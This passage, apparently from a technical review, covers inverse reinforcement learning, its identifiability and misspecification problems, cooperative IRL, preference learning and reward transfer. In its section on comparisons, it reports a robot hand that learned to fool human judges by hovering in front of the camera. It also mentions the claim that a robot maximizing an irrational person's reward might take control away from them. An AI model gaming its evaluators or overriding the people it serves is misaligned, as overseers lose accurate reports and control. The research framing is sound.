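| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may make a stop on the way to its goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Simple rule: its goal is whatever it just moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best correlations are very high, but in the first experiment the simple rule did almost as well, because most of the dots' moves pointed clearly to one goal. It failed mainly in cases like the wall with a gap, where the observer has to remember the earlier part of the path. No single version of the model did best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues found that the best version in each experiment also gave the dots' paths the highest probability, so participants may have worked out from the animations what kind of goals the dots had.

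These experiments measured how people interpret behavior. The dots had no goals, and the instructions told participants to think of them as intelligent aliens. The results are therefore good evidence that people do something like inverse reinforcement learning when they watch others, but not that they infer real people's goals correctly. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that our mental models of other people are simpler than people are, just as our intuitive physics is simpler than real physics.

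### Wants and mistakes

Random mistakes, which the parameter β allows for, tend to cancel out over many observations, but systematic mistakes don't. Suppose someone who wants to quit smoking buys cigarettes every day for a month. An observer who uses the noisy-choice formula will become more confident with each purchase that this person values smoking.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how deep this problem goes. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the policy, and many combinations produce the same one:

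| What the smoker wants | How the smoker chooses |
|---|---|
| To smoke | Takes the best action |
| Not to smoke | Takes the worst action |
| Nothing (all rewards are zero) | Buys cigarettes whatever the rewards are |
| To quit | Usually chooses sensibly but gives in to cravings |

All four explanations predict the same purchases, though most people would find the last, or perhaps the first, the most reasonable. Any reward function fits any behavior if the observer is free to choose the planner. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than the usual non-uniqueness of rewards, which varied environments can reduce.

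Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and this takes very little code. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
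2. The first three explanations in the table can each be built from the policy with a few lines of code. For example, the reward can be 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. These explanations are therefore about as simple as possible.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner do the opposite also takes very little code. Whatever the true explanation is, one with exactly the opposite reward is about equally simple.
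4. A reasonable explanation has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to get such differences right.

The first three steps depend on a programming language in which these basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call the fourth step a conjecture and support it with informal arguments, including that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational. But the third step is a serious problem even without the fourth, because it means an observer who relies on simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

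### Assumptions and other evidence

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a few may be enough to infer the rest from data. Baker and colleagues make such an assumption when they fix the planner in their model in advance as noisy but goal-directed.

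*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve on the standard assumptions. Researchers can add known biases to the planner by hand, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, or try to learn the planner from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* takes the second approach, as did Shah and colleagues in 2019, who found it difficult to learn people's biases without some prior knowledge of them.

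Evidence other than behavior can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one hand that Bob could hold would beat hers, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, yet Alice is acting rationally under either one.

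If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to find out what she wants. If the program estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above 50 percent, it wants to win the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behavior and calls when the chance is below 50 percent, it wants Bob to win. This works only if the reader knows what the program's variables stand for, and nobody can yet read a human brain this way. One could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting her actions still requires assuming that she isn't, for example, always choosing the worst one.

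Another option is to ask, as Rust did with Zurcher. People's answers are useful evidence, though something as minor as the order of the questions can change them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) combines asking with demonstrations. Suppose a person who isn't thinking about the laptop on the table shows a robot how to carry coffee across a room. If they carry the cup over the laptop, that is weak evidence that they don't mind the risk. The method gives each feature its own version of β and sets it low for features that the person seems to have ignored. It then collects more demonstrations after the person is told to pay attention to those features.

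### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model can distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that the effect depends on the mistake. They measured the distance between the true and the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies in the same order.

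If the observer has the wrong β, the distance is still zero. Halving β doubles the inferred rewards, which doesn't change the ranking. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics, there is no guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5. At that distance, the two rewards are almost unrelated.

The discount factor matters so much because of potential-based rewards. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 neither seeks out nor avoids a certain room, and every visit lasts one step. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 could infer a reward of 910 points for entering and −1,000 for leaving, because 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 is zero. A machine that maximizes this reward with the correct discount factor of 0.9 gains 10 points on every visit, so it may keep walking in and out of the room.

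An inferred reward this strange is unlikely if the observer considers only small or simple rewards. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward isn't excluded. Their results are about what an observer can guarantee, so they don't show that errors this large are common.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic. They too found that a tiny error in the model can lead to a huge error in the reward, but to prove it they had to construct a person whose behavior was odd at exactly the actions in the data. They then showed that, under a further assumption, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most

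(2 / c) × the average error of the model

The model's error is the divergence between the predicted and actual choice probabilities, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from the further assumption that, roughly, once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it does not become more attractive again as the parameter keeps rising. If this holds, halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the reward error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails.

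Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, because they didn't properly account for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then tried to infer the pad's position using a series of models of how people fly, from one that assumed near-perfect flying to one that matched the imitation. The closer the model was to the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

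This is encouraging, but the pad's position was the only unknown. With a single number to infer, few wrong answers could produce the same behavior, whereas Skalse and Abate allowed every possible reward function. The two papers are therefore less contradictory than they look, because a small error in the model is less dangerous when the observer already knows most of what the person might want.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this view. It considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal of the task, so that a reward close to the true one explains everything the expert does. The learned reward then works about as well in new environments as the expert does. The smoker is a harder case, because the reward that best fits the purchases may be far from what the smoker wants.

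### Serving a reward without adopting it

In the mid-2010s, Russell returned to the 1998 idea with a new purpose. Researchers were increasingly worried that a powerful machine with a slightly wrong objective could do great harm, and inferring the objective from people's behavior looked like an alternative to writing it down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper Russell wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, uses "value alignment problem" to mean the problem of giving a machine the right objective. It cites the 1998 abstract as one of the sources of inverse reinforcement learning, but the citation doesn't show that Russell already had AI safety in mind in 1998.

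Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in the simplest plan, which is for a robot to infer a person's reward and then maximize it as its own. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning would learn to get coffee for itself, when its goal should be for the person to have coffee. Second, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task well without considering the robot. Someone who wanted to teach the robot would behave differently, for instance by showing it where the spare coffee is.

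Their solution is a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action and the robot's action. The parameter θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach it.

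In their example, the players make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ ranges from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they get 1 point, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 points to gain 4.1. Making one of each is the best choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

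The example also shows why the robot's uncertainty matters. If the person hasn't acted yet and every θ is equally likely, the robot's best choice is to make 50 of each, for 50 points. If it could find out θ first, it would average about 67.8 points, so it should be willing to give up as many as about 17.8 points to ask. A robot certain that θ is 0.5 would also make 50 of each, but would have no reason to ask or to watch what the person does.

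Games in which players have private information are usually extremely hard to solve. This one is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a partially observable problem with a single decision-maker, in which the robot only needs to track the current state and its beliefs about θ. Such problems are still difficult, but much easier than games with private information in general.

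They also tested teaching on a simulated grid with several areas of high reward. An ordinary expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teacher visited the other good areas as well. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that watched the teacher lost significantly less reward than those that watched the expert. The robot did best when it assumed the person's choices were somewhat noisy. If it assumed they were perfect, it couldn't distinguish between the many rewards that would lead to the same path, and if it assumed they were random, it learned nothing.

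The people in this experiment were simulated, however, and the theory assumes that the two players can agree on their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow such a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies to the game, because the robot still has to assume something about how θ leads to the person's actions. If that assumption is wrong, uncertainty about θ won't correct it. Even if it is right, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, a robot designed only to maximize an irrational person's reward may do best by taking control away from them.

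Russell presented these ideas to general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and that human behavior should be its main source of evidence about them.

### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations doesn't work when nobody can do the task. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person could hardly have demonstrated a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, so people instead watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip.

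The researchers trained a neural network to predict a reward at each step. If the predicted rewards add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the probability that the person prefers the first is

exp R₁ / ( exp R₁ + exp R₂ )

If the predicted rewards total 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the probability that the person picks the first is 88 percent. If the person picks the second, training adjusts the network to narrow or reverse the gap. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximizes the predicted reward, and people compare clips of the new behavior. Training the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

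This method still infers a reward from human choices, using the same formula that describes Zurcher's choices and the movements of Baker and colleagues' dots. But the choices are now judgments about behavior instead of the behavior itself, so the person only has to recognize a good backflip, which is much easier than performing one.

Judgments contain systematic mistakes too. In another of the team's experiments, people judged clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The network learned from their judgments to reward the appearance of a grasp, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping the object.

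Language-model developers adopted the method on a large scale. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, people ranked different answers to the same request, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Newer training also uses rewards that don't come from human judgments. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its R1 model on math and programming with rules that check whether an answer is correct, so the designers were again writing the reward by hand. For open-ended requests, where no such rule exists, DeepSeek still used reward models trained on preferences.

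## Reward as the shortest and most portable description of a task

People who infer a reward from demonstrations or comparisons usually hope it will be more useful than a record of the behavior. The best-known reason is Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng wrote that the entire field of reinforcement learning rests on this presupposition. The three properties need separate tests, because a description can be short without being portable.

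### Succinct

Suppose a robot has to reach one goal in a grid of 10 by 10 cells and can move in four directions. A policy written as a table lists a move for each cell. Each move takes 2 bits, so the table takes 200 bits. The reward function only has to identify which of the 100 cells is the goal, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A table of values that lists each cell's distance from a goal in the corner, which ranges from 0 to 18 steps, takes about 425 bits.

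The 6.6 bits are enough only for a robot that already knows the grid and can plan a route. If a wall may stand between any two neighboring cells, a map of the walls takes 180 bits, one for each pair of neighbors. The map and the goal together take about 187 bits, only slightly less than the policy's 200, and the robot also needs a planning program. The saving is large when the robot has many tasks in the same grid. For ten tasks, the policy tables take 2,000 bits, while one map and ten goals take fewer than 250.

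Some policies can also be written more briefly than as a table. In a grid without walls, the rule "move sideways to the goal's column, then up or down" covers all 100 cells and needs only the goal's location. More generally, a reward function, a map and a planner together describe the policy, so the policy's shortest description can't be longer than all three combined. Some reward functions are longer than their policies. If every cell has its own 8-bit reward, the reward function takes 800 bits and the policy table still takes 200.

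How often real tasks have short rewards is an empirical question. Abbeel and Ng cite research on movement in which simple objectives, usually constructed by hand, often explain complicated behavior. For example, the minimum jerk principle explains limb movements in primates by assuming that acceleration changes as smoothly as possible. These examples come from successful searches for a simple objective, so they don't show how common such objectives are.

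### When judging is easier than acting

A short reward function might also be easier to learn than a policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on language models. Developers can use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or to adjust the language model directly so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred answers.

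Training a policy through a reward model seems wasteful, because the reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons and so can't contain more information about them than the comparisons do. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, this approach produces the same policy as training directly on the comparisons. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions, where a policy's reward for an answer is the sum of the log probabilities it assigns to the answer's words.

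In practice, the reward approach did better when Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize text. They used the same starting model, comparisons and optimization method for both approaches. For the reward approach, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers then trained the language model on the best and worst. When GPT-4o judged the finished models' summaries, the reward approach's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same as the researchers varied the number of comparisons.

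They explain that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples. In their maze example, a learner can infer the reward just by seeing that paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others. To learn the policy directly, it has to see which direction is best in every cell.

If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as acting. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways:

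| Task | Judging compared with writing | Gain from using a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | Easier | 10–12 points |
| Two-word summaries | About as hard, because there is so little to write | About 1 point |
| Summaries scored by their overlap with a reference summary | About as hard, because a judge that knows the reference could simply copy it | None |

The explanation also fits their finding that a reward model much smaller than the language model ranked summaries about as well as one of the same size. Other explanations fit the results less well. For example, if the reward approach did better because it trained on more examples, adding texts should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of texts barely changed the result.

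These experiments cover one kind of task and one family of models, and Swamy and colleagues did not directly measure how complex the learned rewards and policies were. Still, the two tests could easily have contradicted the explanation. They support a narrower claim, that learning a reward helps when the reward is simpler than the policy and data are limited. If the explanation is right, there should be no gap with unlimited comparisons. Swamy and colleagues trace the classical form of the argument to Ng and Russell, who implicitly assumed that there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies.

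### Robust

A robust definition of a task should stay correct when the environment changes slightly. For the delivery robot with two chargers, the best policy was always to go right to the fast charger, through a door that stuck two times in ten.

If the door gets worse and sticks nine times in ten, the corridor's value falls from 9.8 to 5.3. Going right from the hall is then worth 4.7, less than the 5 points at the slow charger. The old policy is now wrong, but the reward of 10 points for plugging into the fast charger is still correct. A robot that plans again with the same reward and the new odds will turn left.

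This depends on how the designer writes the reward. If the designer instead specifies the expected reward of 8 points for going right in the corridor, and keeps it after the door gets worse, the robot earns 8 points for every push, whether or not the door opens. The corridor's calculated value is then 8 / (1 − 0.81), or about 42, and the robot keeps choosing the bad door.

Someone who infers the reward from behavior can't tell which version is right. Each of these rewards for pushing the door averages 8 points when it sticks two times in ten, so all three lead to the same behavior:

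| Reward if the door opens | Reward if it sticks | Average at the old door | Average at the new door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 | 40 | 8 | 36 |

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an inferred reward isn't guaranteed to lead to the right policy under different dynamics, even if the dynamics differ in only one state. This holds under the standard models of behavior, including perfect optimization and two kinds of noisy choice. The paper also proves that there is no guarantee if the discount factor changes, except in trivial environments.

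### Transferable

The old policy table also fails after larger changes, such as when someone builds a wall across the shortest route in the 10 by 10 grid and the table sends the robot into it. The goal has not moved, so a robot with the same reward and an updated map can find another route if one exists. The true reward therefore transfers to the new layout, although an inferred reward may not.

Suppose a machine moves along a track of five squares. It has two buttons. The right button moves it one square to the right and the left button one square to the left, and at either end it stays where it is if it can't go further. The demonstrator wants it to be on the rightmost square and always presses the right button. Two possible rewards explain this equally well:

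- 1 point for every step on the rightmost square
- 1 point for every press of the right button

Now an engineer swaps the wires, so that the right button moves the machine left. With the first reward, a new learner presses the left button and reaches the rightmost square. If it starts in the middle, it earns 0.9² × 10, or 8.1 points. With the second reward, it presses the right button forever and reaches the leftmost square. It earns the maximum of 10 points under the inferred reward, but zero under the true one.

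An algorithm can find a reward like the second one without making an obvious mistake, because the potential-based changes described by Ng, Harada and Russell can produce such a reward from the true one. If the potential of each square is its value under the best policy, from 6.6 on the left to 10 on the right, the changed reward for pressing right is 0 on every square. For pressing left, it ranges from about −0.7 to −1.7, so the changed reward favors the right button everywhere without singling out the rightmost square.

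The change is harmless if the added reward depends on where the machine lands, because swapping the wires then also swaps the bonuses. It causes trouble if the observer records the bonus as a reward for pressing a button. On the original track, pressing right and moving right always went together, so the observer cannot tell from the behavior which one was rewarded.

### Tests with a maze and a disabled robot

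Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by separating the reward from any bonus that depends on the dynamics. In their method, one neural network learns to distinguish the expert's moves from a learner's, while the learner trains to make its moves harder to distinguish. The network scores a move from state s to state s′ as

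f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the inferred reward and h is a potential that can absorb the bonuses. For a new environment, the researchers discard h and train a policy on g alone. Since g depends only on the state, it can't reward pressing a button.

They proved that this restriction is enough if the true reward also depends only on the state, the expert chooses actions probabilistically, and a chain of links connects every pair of states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Under these conditions, an inferred state-only reward that explains the expert's policy differs from the true reward only by a constant and works under any dynamics.

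Their first test used small random problems with 16 states, four actions, and a reward in only one state. With the restriction, the method recovered the true reward and led to the best policy under new dynamics. Without it, the inferred reward led to a policy only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

In a second experiment, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a maze. The opening past a wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only the restricted method consistently got the point to the goal. The other inferred rewards favored the old path, which was now blocked.

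The hardest test changed the body instead of the maze. The expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" running forward. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so the old gait no longer worked. The earlier method in this table is GAN-GCL, which judges entire trajectories instead of single moves:

| What the disabled ant used | Average score over five runs |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
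| State-only reward from Fu and colleagues' method | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from the earlier method | −43.4 |
| Reward for states and actions from the earlier method | −44.8 |
| Policy learned by imitating the healthy ant | −58.8 |

With the inferred reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, a movement that no demonstration had shown. This is good evidence that an inferred reward can transfer when a policy can't. But the ant scored less than half of what it did with the true reward, so the transfer was only partial. The earlier method's state-only reward also failed, which suggests that restricting the reward to states is not enough if the method can't learn the original task well.

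Restricting the reward to depend only on the state also rules out some rewards, such as one that penalizes effort. On an ordinary imitation task with a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah, the method scored 1,839 without the restriction and 892 with it. Anyone who adds the restriction assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, and the demonstrations may not show whether it does.

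*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm and the environment affect whether the method recovers a transferable reward. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the condition about linked states with one on the rank (the number of linearly independent rows) of a matrix built from the dynamics.

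### How different the training environments must be

Another way to get a transferable reward is to watch experts in more than one environment. On the track, a single demonstration with the wires swapped would show whether the expert wants to reach the rightmost square, because an expert with that goal would start pressing left.

Cao and colleagues' 2021 proof that two environments can be enough to identify the reward assumes that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how the result can fail with a limited number of recordings. In their example, the experts prefer one of two states, but their actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. Experts who preferred the other state would behave almost identically.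 The two environments meet the formal condition for identifying the reward, yet an observer could infer the opposite of the true reward and still explain the behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do have an effect, a machine with the inferred reward would try to avoid the state the experts wanted.

What matters is therefore how different the environments are. In each environment, behavior leaves a certain set of reward changes undetected. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat these sets as planes in a space of rewards and measure an angle θ between them. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, then in any new environment the loss under the true reward is at most

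ε̂ / ( C sin²(θ/2) )

Dividing by sin²(θ/2) multiplies the error by 4 at an angle of 60 degrees and by more than 130 at 10 degrees. The constant C depends on the problem and can be tiny. Under the most common model of noisy choice, the guaranteed limit on the loss grows exponentially with how far ahead the experts look. The formula describes the worst case, so actual losses may be much smaller, but it guarantees little about long tasks.

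Their experiments used a grid with wind that sometimes pushed the agent an extra step. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The researchers then tested the inferred reward with a south wind, and again with no wind but rearranged controls, much like the swapped buttons. Stronger winds made the two training environments more different and improved transfer in both tests.

A reward inferred from a single expert can also transfer if the new environment is similar enough to the old one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove an upper limit on the loss, and this limit grows as the two environments become less alike. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) also gives guarantees for using inferred rewards elsewhere, under its weak transferability condition, which relates the new environment and policy to those in the data.

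When researchers know the true reward, they can measure how close an inferred reward is to it without training a policy in every new environment. Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, introduced a distance called EPIC, which ignores changes that leave the best policy the same, such as potential-based bonuses. He showed that two rewards with a small EPIC distance lead to policies with similar returns, even under different dynamics. Researchers can use EPIC to test methods in simulation, but not to certify a reward inferred from a person, because the person's true reward is unknown.

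### Tasks that no reward can define

So far, every task has had a true reward. But some tasks may not have one. Suppose a hospital allows a delivery robot to keep to the left or to the right, provided it does the same in every corridor. The robot always passes through corridor A and then corridor B, and a reward function scores its choice in each:

| Policy | Allowed? | Total score |
|---|---|---|
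| Left in A, left in B | Yes | A-left + B-left |
| Right in A, right in B | Yes | A-right + B-right |
| Left in A, right in B | No | A-left + B-right |
| Right in A, left in B | No | A-right + B-left |

Whatever numbers the designer chooses, the totals for the two allowed policies add up to the same number as the totals for the two forbidden ones. The allowed policies therefore can't both score higher than both forbidden ones.

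In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. They showed this for three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. One example is "always move the same direction" in a grid. Another example doesn't matter in practice, because the good and bad policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so nobody could see the difference. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments with about four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

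Transfer can also fail more directly, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the machine will operate may then be unable to write a suitable reward, even if they don't have to infer anything.

Abel and colleagues also describe ways to reduce this problem, such as letting acceptable policies have different scores as long as they all score higher than the unacceptable ones. Suppose the hospital's rule is instead to keep right in at most one corridor. If all three acceptable policies must score the same, the forbidden one will score the same too. If their scores may differ, the designer can give fewer points for keeping right.

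They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy with those that differ from it in a single action, writes the comparisons as linear inequalities, and solves them as a linear program. It can also look for one reward that works in several known environments. However, someone must specify which policies are acceptable, which is often the hard part.

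The most general reply is to add memory to the state. If the state in corridor B includes the side the robot took in corridor A, the designer can give a point for choosing the same side again. This solves the hospital's problem with one extra bit. Tasks that depend on the full history need many more states, since 20 two-way choices have over a million possible histories. An observer who wants to infer such a reward also has to guess what the demonstrator remembers.

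*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond individual counterexamples and gives exact conditions for when an ordinary reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

### When a different reward works better

Even if a designer can write down the goal exactly, it may not be the best reward to give the machine. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, distinguishes the designer's reward, which measures success, from the agent's reward, which guides its behavior. The problem is to find the agent's reward R that leads to the highest expected score for the designer:

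R* = argmax_R E[ U(h) ]

Here h is the history of what happens when the agent acts with the reward R, and U(h) is the designer's score for that history.

In one experiment, a simulated agent could eat worms, which were easy to find, or use a worm as bait to catch a fish. The designer valued a fish at 1 point and a worm at 0.04. Starting with no knowledge, the agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes between 1,000 and 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favored worms and penalized fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences. The agent had time to learn to fish, but too little time afterward to score more than it would by eating worms. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favored fish and penalized worms, so that the agent wouldn't eat its bait.

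With the designer's own reward, the agent did not switch to fishing until its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps. Sorg had even adjusted that reward by adding whatever constant worked best for each lifetime. Adding a constant doesn't change the designer's preferences here, but it affects how much a new learner explores.

A different reward can also make up for poor senses. In another experiment, an agent looked for worms in three corridors but couldn't see a worm until it was on the same square. With the designer's reward, the agent kept searching the same places and ate less than one worm in 100,000 steps, far worse than an agent that moved at random. With a reward that included a bonus for actions it had not tried recently, it ate about one worm every 13 steps. An agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate one every 9 steps.

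One reply is that only limited agents need a separate reward. In a version of the corridor experiment where the agent could see the worm, Sorg varied how many steps ahead it planned. Once it planned eight steps ahead, which was enough to find a worm from anywhere, the exploration bonus no longer helped. An agent that can fully maximize the designer's reward never does better with another one. The designer's reward also defines the task in all of these experiments, because Sorg used it to compare the alternatives.

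A reward that compensates for a limitation can itself be portable if the agent keeps the same limitation. Sorg tested agents whose models of the world were wrong in certain places, a dark room in one environment and the area around a large fan in another. The best rewards gave points for eating worms, a penalty for visiting places where the agent's predictions kept failing, and a small bonus for rarely tried actions. A reward tuned in one environment worked almost as well in the other:

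| Reward given to the agent | Worms per 1,000 steps, dark room | Worms per 1,000 steps, fan |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 14 | 34 |
| Tuned for the dark room | 90 | 78 |
| Tuned for the fan | 90 | 81 |

A reward recovered by inverse reinforcement learning may not suit a new machine whose limitations differ from the demonstrator's. Suppose an observer watches the agent with a lifetime of 20,000 steps and recovers its reward perfectly, including the penalty for fish. If the observer gives that reward to a machine that already knows how to fish, the machine will eat worms, even though the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm.

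## Learning from an expert without copying the actions

By 1998, when Russell posed his question, behavioral cloning had produced programs that could steer a van and fly a simulated aircraft. These programs predicted an expert's action directly from the state. In 2000, Ng and Russell still gave learning from an expert as a reason to infer rewards, and in 2004 Abbeel and Ng developed a method based on this idea.

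### Copying a driver and a pilot

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University developed a neural network that drove the Navlab, a converted Chevy van. *ALVINN* describes the first version, which he trained on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction, rather than on a person's driving. The van then followed a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

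Pomerleau later trained the network on a human's driving instead of artificial pictures. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network learned to predict the steering from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image. After about five minutes, the network could take over, even on parts of the road it had never seen. It drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. In the early 1990s, the system drove between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie without intervention, according to Wiblin and Harris (2021) in episode *#92* of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

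A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of how to get back there. Pomerleau solved this by shifting each camera image in software, seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimeters. For each shifted image, the program adjusted the driver's steering to allow for the van's new position. Fourteen of every 15 new training examples therefore showed a situation the driver had not been in. Cloning worked well here partly because Pomerleau knew how a van should return to the center of a road, which the recordings didn't show.

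*Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) describes autopilots trained to copy people flying a simulated aircraft. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) gives the details. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from takeoff to landing, and the simulator logged about 90,000 events. The researchers divided the route into seven stages. For each person and stage, they trained four decision trees, one each for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps. The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly, apparently because simplifying the trees removed many of the pilots' accidental movements.

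The rules did not include the pilot's goals. In a simplified version of the left turn back toward the runway, the autopilot banks left until the heading reads 114, provided the wings aren't already tilted past 8 degrees. If someone moved the runway, the autopilot would make the same turn. Bain and Sammut thought this lack of goals was one reason the clones were brittle and could fail entirely in situations outside their training data.

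According to Bratko (1997), researchers had also cloned the skills of people balancing poles and operating cranes by 1997. Bratko wanted to describe an operator's strategy in terms of goals and subgoals so that less gifted operators could learn it.

In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) tried to get a robot arm to swing up a pendulum after watching a demonstration. They found that repeating the demonstrated motion was not enough, so their robot learned a reward function from the demonstration and a model of the task from its own attempts, then used both to plan its movements.

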